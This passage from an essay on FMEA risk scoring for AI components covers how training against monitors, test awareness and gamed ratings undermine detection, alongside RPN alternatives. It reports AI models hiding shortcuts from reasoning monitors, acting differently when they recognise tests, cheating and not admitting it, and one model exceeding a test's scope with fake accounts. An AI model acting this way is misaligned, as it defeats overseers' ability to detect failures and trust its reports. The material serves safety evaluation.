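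A control can also keep working when the component it guards is attacked. In the earlier hypothetical attack, faint noise made the lesion model miss lesions. The radiologist would still see them, so the D for human review might barely change. A second lesion model used as a checker could easily fail on the same altered scans.

### Training against the monitor

A hypothetical AI system does office tasks and fails in 5% of them. An automatic monitor catches 80% of the failures. The developers then train the system with a penalty each time the monitor flags its work.

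| Share of all tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 5% | 6% |
| Failures the monitor catches | 4% (80% of failures) | 1.2% (20% of failures) |
| Failures that escape | 1% | 4.8% |

The developers see 70% fewer failures. If the team rates occurrence from the failures it sees, O falls from 9 to 8. D stays at 9 because nobody has measured the monitor again. The RPN therefore falls by a ninth, whatever the severity, while the harm from undetected failures rises almost fivefold. The correct ratings after training are 10 for both O and D.

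A more careful team would account for the failures the monitor misses by dividing the observed failure rate of 1.2% by the 80% catch rate. It would estimate that the system fails in 1.5% of tasks and that the monitor misses the failure in 0.3% of tasks. This correction would have been accurate before training, but it now understates the missed failures by a factor of 16.

A monitor's overall catch rate can fall after a system is trained against it, even if the monitor itself gets no worse. Suppose it catches 95% of conspicuous failures and 5% of quiet ones, both before and after training. If its overall catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, the share of failures that are quiet has risen from one-sixth to five-sixths. Because the training penalty applies only to flagged failures, the system can reduce it either by failing less often or by failing in ways the monitor doesn't flag. The training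 score doesn't distinguish between the two, and the second can happen without anyone intending it.

The lesion model could go through a milder version of this if its developers retrained it on the radiologist's corrections. Suppose the model misses 5 lesions in 10,000 scans and the radiologist catches 4 of them. The model learns from the corrections to find 3 of those 4. It can't learn to find the fifth, because the hospital's records list that scan as healthy. The model now misses 2 lesions in 10,000 scans, and the radiologist catches only 1. Occurrence has really improved, from an O of 3 to 2, and the radiologist has less to correct. But the escape rate has risen from 20% to 50%, and the same number of patients leave with an undetected lesion.

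Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

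If a monitor relied entirely on the model mentioning its shortcuts, those two percentages would be the monitor's escape rates. D would rise from between 7 and 8 to 10, while a team that counted mentions would think the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes the report's finding that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during training. If that figure tracks the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. The report also found that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so its percentages are not failure rates for Gemini 4 Argon.

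Training against a monitor can still be worthwhile. If it had cut the office system's failures to 0.5% of tasks, then with an escape rate of 80%, failures would go undetected in 0.4% of tasks, which is better than the original 1%. A team needs the product of the failure rate and the escape rate, which it can't calculate from the alarms alone.

### Behaviour that changes under test

In the best-known case of a product behaving differently under test, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of fitting diesel cars with software that recognized the official laboratory test. The emissions controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

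Suppose the laboratory test catches 99% of ordinary cars with faulty emissions controls, which gives it a detection rating (D) of 4. The correct rating for the Volkswagens was 10. Even 300 clean laboratory tests would have put no upper bound on the cars' emissions on the road. The evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit by factors of 5 to 35.

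Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may recognize a test without anybody having planned it, and developers now see this often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The figure also appears in a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

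The 96% measures how often the model considered the possibility. It doesn't show that the model misbehaved, or that it would have acted differently had it not considered it. Similarly, learner drivers know that the examiner is in the car, and most who pass still drive acceptably afterwards.

Whether awareness changes behaviour has to be measured separately, and the results so far differ. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. For these models, a team that relied on the tests would have overstated the failure rate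 in real use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task measured behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the task was an obvious trap.

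If the difference is real, it matters more for detection than for occurrence. Both 34% and 7% are an O of 10 on the TG-100 scale. But if a developer runs a task like this ten times before release and looks for any cheating, the chance that all ten runs are clean is 1.6% at the higher rate, which is a D of about 5, and 48% at the lower rate, which is a D of 10.

Anthropic's own audits come closer to linking awareness with behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators used tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, they connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection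 is fair, because a team can't correct either O or D without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

People can disagree about which rating to change even when they have the same results. After Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope of an AISI test, newer models behaved better in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test. O should fall if training explains the improvement, but if awareness explains it, O should stay the same and D should rise.

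In one set of AISI tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation isn't real. An FMEA team should therefore count a failed test in full but give a clean test less weight if the model may have recognized that it was being tested.

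### Ratings adjusted to the threshold

People can game a worksheet without changing the system. Suppose the hospital has measured the radiologist's escape rate at 20%, so row A now scores 243. Suppose also that any RPN above 125 requires action before the model can stay in use. Taking one point off severity, one off occurrence and two off detection lowers the score to 112. Reasonable raters often differ by that much, so a team under pressure can pick the low end of each range without lying.

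A team can get under the threshold even when all its ratings are correct. The third version of the lesion model in the earlier example missed lesions in 0.15% of scans, for an O of 5 and an RPN of 180. If the team splits that row into three causes, such as three parts of the body, each with a rate of 0.05%, each new row gets an O of 3 and an RPN of 108. All three rows are then below the threshold, although patients are no safer. The team could prevent this by adding up the rates of all rows that share a failure mode before applying the threshold.

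Goodhart's law, in its common form, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists "Goodharting" among the risks it considers in training models, and Shebl and colleagues warned that the same thing can happen when people fill in worksheets. Published worksheets usually give only the final ratings, so readers can't tell how often this happens.

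A reviewer can look for signs that ratings were adjusted to keep RPNs from exceeding a threshold of 125. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of severity, occurrence and detection ratings, 67 give an RPN from 100 to 125 and 66 give one from 126 to 150, so a long worksheet with 30 rows in the lower band and 5 in the upper one deserves a closer look. This is only a rough screen, since real ratings don't spread evenly over the combinations and a team may have reduced the risks that were above the threshold.

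It is better to remove the opportunity to game the ratings. One group can supply the rates and another can set the threshold, and the team can record the evidence for every rating it changes. Lowering D would then require a new measurement of the control. These steps don't make a guess more accurate, but they stop it from drifting towards a number that lets the team avoid work.

### How far the remedies restore the rating

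The simplest remedy for training effects is to keep some checks out of training. Dragan and Popa give the accidental penalty as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Keeping a check's earlier detection score (D) is easier to justify if the check has never influenced training and differs enough from the checks that have.

In the office example, suppose the developers had held back a second monitor that also catches 95% of conspicuous failures and 5% of quiet ones. It would cut escapes only from 4.8% of tasks to about 4.5%, because most of the escapes are quiet failures. Judging by the monitor's original catch rate of 80%, the developers would expect a cut to about 1%.

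Developers can also make a held-back check less reliable by retraining until a version passes. A bad version will eventually pass by chance, as with repeated clean tests.

Independent checks work better if they use different evidence, as the road measurements did for Volkswagen. This could mean following up patients for the lesion model, or redoing a random sample of finished tasks by hand for the office system. Such checks can restore most of a rating's value because they test the result itself. However, they are slow and expensive, and a year-long follow-up protects only later patients.

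Some checks, such as asking the model about its own behaviour, are less independent than they seem. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, points out that developers have used models to debug the software that tests them. Outside evaluators avoid some of these problems, but they need deeper access to make their tests hard to game, according to Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour.

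OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people search for bad behaviour. It also explains where each method falls short. As with a second lesion model, an extra method helps only if it can catch problems the others miss.

The third remedy is to measure D again after every change in training, using failures from the new version, including ones that raised no alarm. Old test cases are no use for this. The office monitor would still catch 80% of the failures the developers had stored from the earlier version, because neither the monitor nor those failures have changed.

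A modest audit can estimate how many failures the monitor misses. In 10,000 tasks after training, the monitor flags 120 failures. If people carefully check 200 of the other 9,880 tasks, they can expect to find about 10 failures, which suggests that the monitor missed about 490 across all 9,880. The estimated escape rate is therefore 80%, with a 95% range from about 67% to 88%. This estimate is imprecise, but the whole range corresponds to a D of 10, so 200 checks are enough to show that the old score of 9 is wrong. Rarer failures, such as those in row A, would need far more checks.

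Retesting restores the rating only for the model version tested. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A D rating from last year's model is therefore weak evidence about this year's model, even if the monitor is the same. Retesting also doesn't solve test awareness, because a model might recognize the retest.

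The strictest rule is to score D as if any check the system was optimized against did not exist. In the office example, this puts undetected failures at 6% of tasks, close to the true figure of 4.8%. If training had left the monitor as good as before, with 5% of tasks failing and 1% failing undetected, the rule would overstate undetected failures by a factor of five. It would also give developers no credit for improving the monitor. A team can apply the rule by default straight after training, keep the monitor running, and lower D once an audit of unflagged tasks shows what the monitor still catches.

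## Schemes that keep the three ratings

Most proposed replacements for the RPN keep the S, O and D ratings but combine them with a lookup table, a sorting rule or another formula instead of multiplying them. This can remove flaws caused by the multiplication, such as giving a lethal failure and a cosmetic one the same score, but it doesn't make guessed ratings more accurate.

A scheme for a learned component therefore also has to cope with poor ratings. The missed lesion in row A is a good test of this. The hospital rated it S9, O3 and D4, but five misses in 10,000 scans would fit any O from 2 to 5, and the studies of human reviewers suggest that D could be as high as 10.

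### Action priority

AIAG and VDA introduced action priority (AP) in their 2019 handbook, and SAE International added it to its J1739 standard in 2021. The team does no arithmetic. It finds the band for severity, then the band for occurrence, then the band for detection, and reads off a high, medium or low priority. The official table runs over several pages, but Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, condenses it into one matrix. These are the entries for the two severity bands that the lesion worksheet uses:

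| S | O | D 1 | D 2–4 | D 5–6 | D 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 9–10 | 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 9–10 | 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 4–6 | 8–10 | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 4–6 | 6–7 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4–6 | 4–5 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| 4–6 | 2–3 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

An occurrence rating of 1 always gives a low priority. For a high priority, the team must act or document a strong case that current controls are enough. For a medium priority, it should do one or the other, and for a low priority it doesn't have to do either.

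AP usually corrects the RPN's worst mistakes. Barsalou compares a life-threatening failure (S10, O6, D2) with a barely noticeable one (S2, O6, D10). Both have an RPN of 120, but the first gets a high priority and the second a low one. *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making* (Komatina, Marinković and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case from a factory that sews leather car upholstery. Needle damage (S9, O4, D4) gets a high priority with an RPN of 144, while incorrect thread tension (S7, O5, D6) gets a medium priority with an RPN of 210.

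On the lesion worksheet, AP does worse than the RPN. It gives the missed lesion a low priority, the false alarm a medium one and the rejected scan a low one. Under AP, the hospital should deal with the false alarm or justify leaving it, but can ignore the missed lesion, which caused at least five times as much expected loss under the earlier cost assumptions. Although severity counts most in the AP table, a row with a severity of 9 can still get a low priority if its other two ratings are low.

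The problem arises partly because the hospital took its O and D from the TG-100 scale, while AIAG and VDA designed AP for their own rating tables. According to Quality Digest, the handbook's tables for manufacturing processes rate the kind of control instead of a probability. Human inspection must get a D of at least 6. If the hospital applied that rule to the radiologist, the missed lesion would rise to medium priority, the same as the false alarm. The handbook's tables also reserve an O of 1 for cases where the cause physically can't produce the failure. No lesion model could meet that standard, whereas an O of 1 on the TG-100 scale allows two failures a year at a hospital that reads 20,000 scans.

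A team that rates the kind of control doesn't have to invent a percentage, but this also weakens the link between O and an actual failure rate. AIAG & VDA (2020) even removed an alternative table that based O on predictions of failure over time in its list of corrections to the handbook.

AP also gives little credit for detection when failures are common. Quality Digest describes a drill that made holes in the wrong place if a worker positioned the part badly. An electrical contact costing about $25 stopped the drill whenever the part was out of position, and the errors disappeared. D fell from 8 to 2, but the priority stayed high because S was 7 and O was still 8. Developers of a learned component may face the same problem, since adding a monitor is often easier than preventing errors. AP's bias against detection may be an advantage here, because D ratings for such monitors are often too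 optimistic.

Uncertainty in O and D can move the missed lesion from low priority to high. An O of 4 instead of 3 is enough to do this. If O stays at 3, a D of 5 makes the priority medium and a D of 7 makes it high. Within the plausible range of ratings, the hospital could therefore have no duty to act or the strongest duty.

### Does AP reduce the work?

Barsalou compared the number of actions that AP and the RPN would require for 10,000 simulated failures. To generate them, Barsalou made separate lists for S, O and D, each with 1,000 copies of every rating from 1 to 10, then shuffled each list and combined the three. With an RPN threshold of 100, 5,141 failures required action. With AP, 3,199 had high priority, and 5,275 had high or medium priority. The paper's significance test used 5,254 for the combined high and medium count and found no significant difference from the RPN threshold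 (p = 0.11).

The simulation's results mainly reflect how the AP table assigns priorities. Counting all 1,000 possible combinations of ratings in Barsalou's matrix gives almost the same shares, with 322 high, 210 medium and 468 low. Real worksheets don't use all combinations equally. Barsalou notes that an organization with severe failures will have more high priorities, and one with mostly trivial failures will have fewer. Barsalou used the threshold of 100 only for the comparison and advises against using any RPN threshold in practice.

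A shorter list of actions is better only if it leaves out the right failures. In the simulation, 625 failures had low priority despite an RPN of at least 100. The missed lesion, with an RPN of 108, is in this group.

### Sorting by severity first

Wheeler avoids arithmetic by writing the ratings side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first, occurrence second and detection third. The team sorts the codes from highest to lowest. Occurrence then affects the order only among failures of equal severity, and detection only among failures that tie on severity and occurrence. Wheeler recommends ratings from 1 to 5, which give 125 different codes, one for each combination.

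Halving the lesion worksheet's ratings and rounding up gives 522 for the missed lesion, 311 for the rejected scan and 242 for the false alarm. The missed lesion now comes first, but the rejected scan now ranks above the false alarm. On the earlier figures, 0.4 rejected scans go unnoticed per million, compared with 50 to 100 accepted false alarms. The new order is therefore right only if an unnoticed rejection does at least 125 times as much harm as an unnecessary round of tests. That is hard to believe, since the original worksheet rates their severity at 5 and 4.

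A reader of Wheeler's article raised the same problem by asking whether 799 or 811 is the higher risk. The code ranks 811 first because its first digit, severity, is higher. On the TG-100 percentages, failure 799 happens and goes undetected at least 4,000 times per million, while failure 811 does so once in 100 million. This order would be justified only if one extra point of severity made a failure 400,000 times as harmful. Using five levels doesn't solve the problem, since 511 still ranks above 455.

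The code's advantage is that the missed lesion ranks first whatever its O and D ratings are. Its code can range from 511 to 555, while the codes for the other two rows are always below 400.

### Matrices of severity and occurrence

Many organizations leave out detection and use a grid with severity on one axis and frequency on the other. The cells are coloured, usually from green for low risk to red for high. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the grid as a screening tool that can help decide which issues to treat first and which to set aside.

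Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the weekly leak would get a higher severity rating, so its overall risk would be high and the hourly leak's would be medium. Yet the hourly leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the weekly leak.

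The errors are worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain Cox's argument in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* with a grid of four cells. Severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is a medium risk if one of the two is high and a low risk if neither is. If frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, a hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15. It is a medium risk, and the product is 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, so it is a low risk, but the product is 0.14. Whenever frequency and severity are related this way, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one, so a team would do better to pick at random than to use the grid.

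Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated because safety work concentrates on making severe failures rare. Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether a risk matrix would misorder risks in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, where the correlation was −0.81. The matrix ranked the real infections in the right order, although those in the low category differed in risk by a factor of 1,000. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added four artificial infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. That seems fair, since the matrix ordered the real infections correctly but few of them fell outside the lowest category.

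The lesion worksheet has the same pattern, with a rare severe failure and a common mild one. On a four-cell grid that counts ratings of 6 or more as high, the two rows that matter most, the missed lesion and the false alarm, are both medium risks, and the rejected scan is low. The missed lesion stays at medium for any O from 2 to 5. The grid doesn't use D, so its results would not change if the hospital found that the radiologist overlooks 20% of the model's misses instead of 1%.

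Cox also set a minimum standard for a matrix, called weak consistency. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), it requires every risk in the top category (red) to be larger than every risk in the bottom one (green). A red cell therefore cannot share an edge with a green cell, because hazards just either side of that edge would be almost equally risky. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the papers in one review coloured their matrices inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

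AP has the same defect. When D is 4, a failure rated S10 and O3 has low priority, while one rated S9 and O4 has high priority. On the TG-100 scale, the second failure is only twice as frequent as the first. If a catastrophe (S10) is more than twice as bad as possible very serious harm (S9), AP ranks the two failures in the wrong order.

### Using only the order of the ratings

Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, propose a calculation that needs no multiplication or addition of ratings. The team first gives S, O and D each an importance from 1 to 10. A failure's score is then

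score = the smallest of max(11 − importance, rating) across S, O and D

Subtracting the importance from 11 reverses the scale. If detection has an importance of 1, its term becomes 10 whatever the rating, so it can't lower the score. If all three ratings have an importance of 10, the score is the lowest rating. A failure therefore scores high only if it has high ratings on everything the team considers important.

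| Importance of S, O, D | A: lesion missed | B: false alarm | C: scan rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10, 8, 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10, 5, 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 5, 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Franceschini and Galetto tried these four sets of importances on four failures of a cooling fan. To break ties for first place, they counted how many of each failure's ratings exceeded the shared score. A different failure came first under each set. On the lesion worksheet, the false alarm ranks first under the first two sets and the missed lesion under the third. Under the fourth, the two tie even after the tie-break.

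With equal importances, better evidence hardly changes the scores. If the hospital measured the radiologist's escape rate at 20%, the missed lesion's D would rise to 9, but its score would stay at 3 because O is still the lowest rating. With importances of 10, 5 and 1, the missed lesion ranks first for every possible O and D, but only because severity decides the order.

The method also assumes that a given level represents the same degree of danger on every scale, so that a severity of 4 is comparable to a detection rating of 4. This is a weaker assumption than the RPN requires, but nothing in the TG-100 table supports it. Franceschini and Galetto also mention a variant that takes the largest value where the original takes the smallest. With equal importances, it would rank the missed lesion first with a 9, ahead of the false alarm with a 7, so the ranking depends on the choice of rule as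 well as the ratings.

### Other formulas

Ciani and colleagues compared the RPN with four formulas that use the same ratings. Applied to the lesion worksheet, they give:

| Formula | A: lesion missed | B: false alarm | C: scan rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| S + O + D | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| 3ˢ + 3ᴼ + 3ᴰ | 19,791 | 2,349 | 261 |
| O × D × eˢ | 97,237 | 1,529 | 594 |
| log₁₀(S × O × D) | 2.03 | 2.05 | 1.30 |

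The logarithm only compresses the scale, so it always gives the same order as the RPN. The other three put the missed lesion first.

Adding the three ratings has the best theoretical justification, and the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes this method for ratings on a logarithmic scale. If every extra point on every scale multiplied the rate or the harm by the same factor, adding ratings would be equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, so the sums would rank failure modes by expected loss. The steps of the TG-100 scale are too uneven for this. Ties are also very common, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 28 different sums.

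In the third formula, each extra point of severity makes a failure count as about 2.7 times as bad. Five extra points make it count as 148 times as bad, which outweighs any possible difference in O and D, since their product can't exceed 100. The missed lesion therefore always ranks above the false alarm. The factor of 148 comes from a mathematical constant chosen to reduce ties, not from an estimate of harm, so its closeness to the 100 assumed in the earlier cost example is a coincidence.

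Ciani and colleagues tried the formulas on ten failures in a railway air-conditioning system, which three reliability experts had rated. All the formulas ranked an electrical fault in one of the blowers first but disagreed about the rest. The sum gave three failures the same score of 21, and the formula with severity as the exponent moved the three most severe failures to the top. The researchers concluded that the ordinary RPN gave the most reasonable order, but this was a judgement about which list looked right, because they had no separate record of harm to check it against. The manufacturer also supplied failure rates for the occurrence ratings, and developers of learned components usually lack such data.

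### Fuzzy, grey and multi-criteria methods

Many methods let experts use words such as "moderate" instead of exact ratings. Fuzzy methods turn each word into a range with a most plausible value. Grey relational analysis scores a failure by how close its ratings are to those of a reference case, such as the worst possible failure. Multi-criteria methods weight the ratings and sometimes add other factors, such as cost. Many papers combine these approaches.

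A simple fuzzy version of the sum shows how they work. Suppose the hospital allows one point of doubt on either side of each rating. The missed lesion's O becomes 2 to 4, with 3 the most plausible value, and its total becomes 13 to 19, with a middle of 16. The false alarm's total becomes 12 to 18, with a middle of 15. To rank them, the method reduces each range to a single number, usually near the middle, which gives 16 and 15 again, so the result no longer reflects the doubt. The doubt would affect the ranking only if the ranges were lopsided, and the team would have to judge how lopsided they were.

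The choice of weights matters more. With weights of 0.4 for S and 0.3 each for O and D, the missed lesion scores 5.7 and the false alarm 4.9. Swapping the weights for S and O changes the scores to 5.1 and 5.2, so the false alarm ranks higher.

In the upholstery factory, Komatina and colleagues used a fuzzy method to decide which failures to tackle first:

1. They used AP to discard failures with a low priority, which left 16 of 27.
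2. Five team members rated the importance of four criteria: the RPN, the cost-effectiveness of a remedy, the time it would take and its effect on production. "Very important", for example, became a range from 0.5 to 0.9 with a most plausible value of 0.7.
3. They averaged these ranges to get the weights, and the RPN received the largest.
4. The team agreed on a verbal rating for each failure on the other three criteria.
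5. A formula compared each failure with the best and worst values on each criterion and produced a single index.

Torn fabric ranked first. Needle damage and a faulty feed mechanism had identical ratings (severity 9, occurrence 4, detection 4), but the feed mechanism ranked sixth and needle damage fifteenth, mainly because the remedy for needle damage was poor value. This is sensible for deciding where to spend money next, but the same method would push a dangerous failure of a learned component down the list if nobody knew a cheap way to fix it.

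Komatina and colleagues acknowledge that different weights could change the ranking significantly. They call the result consistent with practical expectations, but they don't compare it with later failures. They also cite an earlier test in which their basic method gave results closer to the conventional RPN than competing methods did. They take this as a sign that the method is suitable, but agreement with the RPN is weak support for a method meant to improve on it.

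Some fuzzy methods replace weights with rules, such as "if severity is high and occurrence is low, then risk is moderate". Ciani and colleagues point out that a full set can contain hundreds of rules, that no expert can realistically judge them all, and that writing them brings back the subjectivity the method was supposed to reduce. Validating weights or rules would require records of many failures and the harm they caused. A team with such records could estimate the rates directly and would need the weights much less.

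### When O and D are barely known

The schemes differ most in how they handle the missed lesion's uncertain ratings. In the following table, the missed lesion's O ranges from 2 to 5 and its D from 4 to 10, while the false alarm keeps its original ratings.

| Scheme | Lesion missed | False alarm | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | 72 to 450 | 112 | Either |
| Action priority | Low to high | Medium | Either |
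| Lowest rating | 2 to 5 | 4 | Either |
| Sum | 15 to 24 | 15 | Missed lesion, or a tie |
| O × D × eˢ | 65,000 to 405,000 | 1,529 | Missed lesion |
| Three-digit code | 512 to 535 | 242 | Missed lesion |

The last two schemes give a stable order because O and D have little or no influence on it, but the ratings are as uncertain as before. Over this range, there could be anywhere from 2 to more than 400 undetected misses per million scans, and the missed lesion would still come first. The hospital can use this order to decide what to examine first, but not to determine whether the model is safe to use.

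Putting severity first also works only if severity ratings differ. Cox points out that nobody can classify severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. A patient whose scan is rejected usually loses a day, but the rejection could delay a cancer diagnosis. A false alarm usually leads to another scan, but it could lead to a biopsy with serious complications. If the hospital rated the worst conceivable effect, all three rows might get S9, and their order would then depend on occurrence, one of the two ratings that the team can't defend. The false alarm's code would be 542, ahead of the missed lesion at 522 and the rejected scan at 511. Under AP, the false alarm would have a high priority and the other two a low one.

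General-purpose models make this worse because almost any error could contribute to serious harm in some situation. Suppose a worksheet for a language model that answers medical questions has 60 rows, and 45 of them get the top severity rating. Wheeler's code has only 25 combinations of O and D for those 45 rows, so at least 21 of them must share a code with another row. The order of the rest depends on guesses about O and D.

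The team could instead rate the most likely effect of each failure, which would spread out the severity ratings. But it would then need to know how often a false alarm leads to a harmful biopsy, and the ranking would no longer reflect rare catastrophes. The US military's criticality formula included a probability of this kind, β, but a scheme that uses only S, O and D has no term for it.

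## Schemes that replace the ratings

A team can also replace the ratings with the probabilities and costs they represent. It can then account for several outcomes of one failure, from a harmless extra scan to a biopsy that goes wrong.

### Expected loss along a chain of events

Kmenta and Ishii, in *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*, analyse failure scenarios instead of failure modes. A failure scenario is a chain of events that runs from a first cause to a final effect. Each scenario has a probability p and a cost c, and the expected loss is the sum over all n scenarios:

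expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Unlike ratings, costs and probabilities can validly be multiplied. Brennan (2017), in *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, traces the idea to a 1993 proposal by Gilchrist, who multiplied the cost of a failure by the number of units built, the probability of failure and the probability that a faulty unit reaches the customer. Kmenta treated detection as part of each scenario's probability, so it needs no separate factor. In Kmenta's example of failing brakes, six causes and two final effects make 12 scenarios.

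*A new method for failure modes and effects analysis* (Xie, 2013) gives detection its own branches in the chain. One example starts with a 10% chance of an oil leak in a car engine. Usually the warning lights come on and the driver notices and stops, which costs $500. If the lights fail or the driver overlooks them, the engine breaks down at a cost of $3,000. The expected loss is about $68, and $46 of it comes from leaks that the driver notices. The RPN leaves out this cost, because better detection can only lower the score.

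Row A of the lesion worksheet can take the same form. Suppose that the earlier cost of $100,000 for an undetected miss is an average, with four in five of these misses found at the patient's next scan, costing $25,000 each, and the fifth found only after the disease has spread, costing $400,000. Suppose also that catching a miss costs $50 in radiologist time.

| What happens after the model misses a lesion | Cases per million scans | Cost of each | Expected loss |
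|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist catches it | 495 | $50 | $24,750 |
| Radiologist overlooks it, next scan shows it | 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Radiologist overlooks it, disease spreads | 1 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The total is about $525,000 per million scans. More than three-quarters of it comes from an outcome that happens once in a million scans, so the total depends most on the rate that is hardest to measure.

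Expected loss can also help a team decide whether a remedy is worth its cost. According to Brennan, Kmenta and Ishii recommend a change if it costs no more than the expected loss. That is right only if the change eliminates the failure. Brennan instead compares the cost of each remedy with the loss it would prevent, and ranks failures by the largest reduction. At 20,000 scans a year, row A's expected loss is about $10,500 a year. A remedy that costs $8,000 a year and prevents half the loss would pass Kmenta and Ishii's test but fail Brennan's, because it would save only about $5,250 a year.

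### Criticality numbers and measured rates

The US military's criticality number, C = β × α × λ × t, also multiplies real quantities. For row A, scans can replace operating hours. Suppose the model raises a false alarm on 1% of scans and misses a lesion on 0.05%. Its error rate (λ) is then 1.05%, and misses are 4.8% of all errors (α). If the radiologist has a 1% chance of overlooking a miss (β) and the hospital does 20,000 scans a year (t), C is about 0.1, so the hospital should expect about one undetected miss every ten years.

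How alarming that sounds depends on the period and the number of users. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that an AI system may be unlikely to cause harm in any one interaction but much more likely to cause it at least once in a year. For row A, the chance of an undetected miss at one hospital is 1 in 200,000 per scan and about 10% per year. Across a hundred such hospitals, there would be about ten undetected misses a year on average.

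The criticality number requires a measured failure rate, and a learned component's rate applies only to one version under one set of operating conditions. A team without such a rate must go back to choosing a rating. Expected loss can use estimates where records are missing, but it requires a probability for every branch and a cost for every outcome.

Replacing the ratings can be too much work. Brennan describes a version by von Ahsen that added the probabilities of different customer reactions and separated internal from external costs. Staff at a car-parts supplier found the formula too difficult, so von Ahsen simplified it by going back to ranks instead of probabilities. The simplified version still gave different scores, 4,688 and 1,065, to two failures that both had an RPN of 112. The *Life Cost Based FMEA Manual*, from the SLAC accelerator laboratory, recommends three or four people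 and says the process can take one to four weeks of full-time work. That is roughly 120 to 640 staff hours, compared with the estimate of 96 for a typical healthcare FMEA.

### Putting a price on injury

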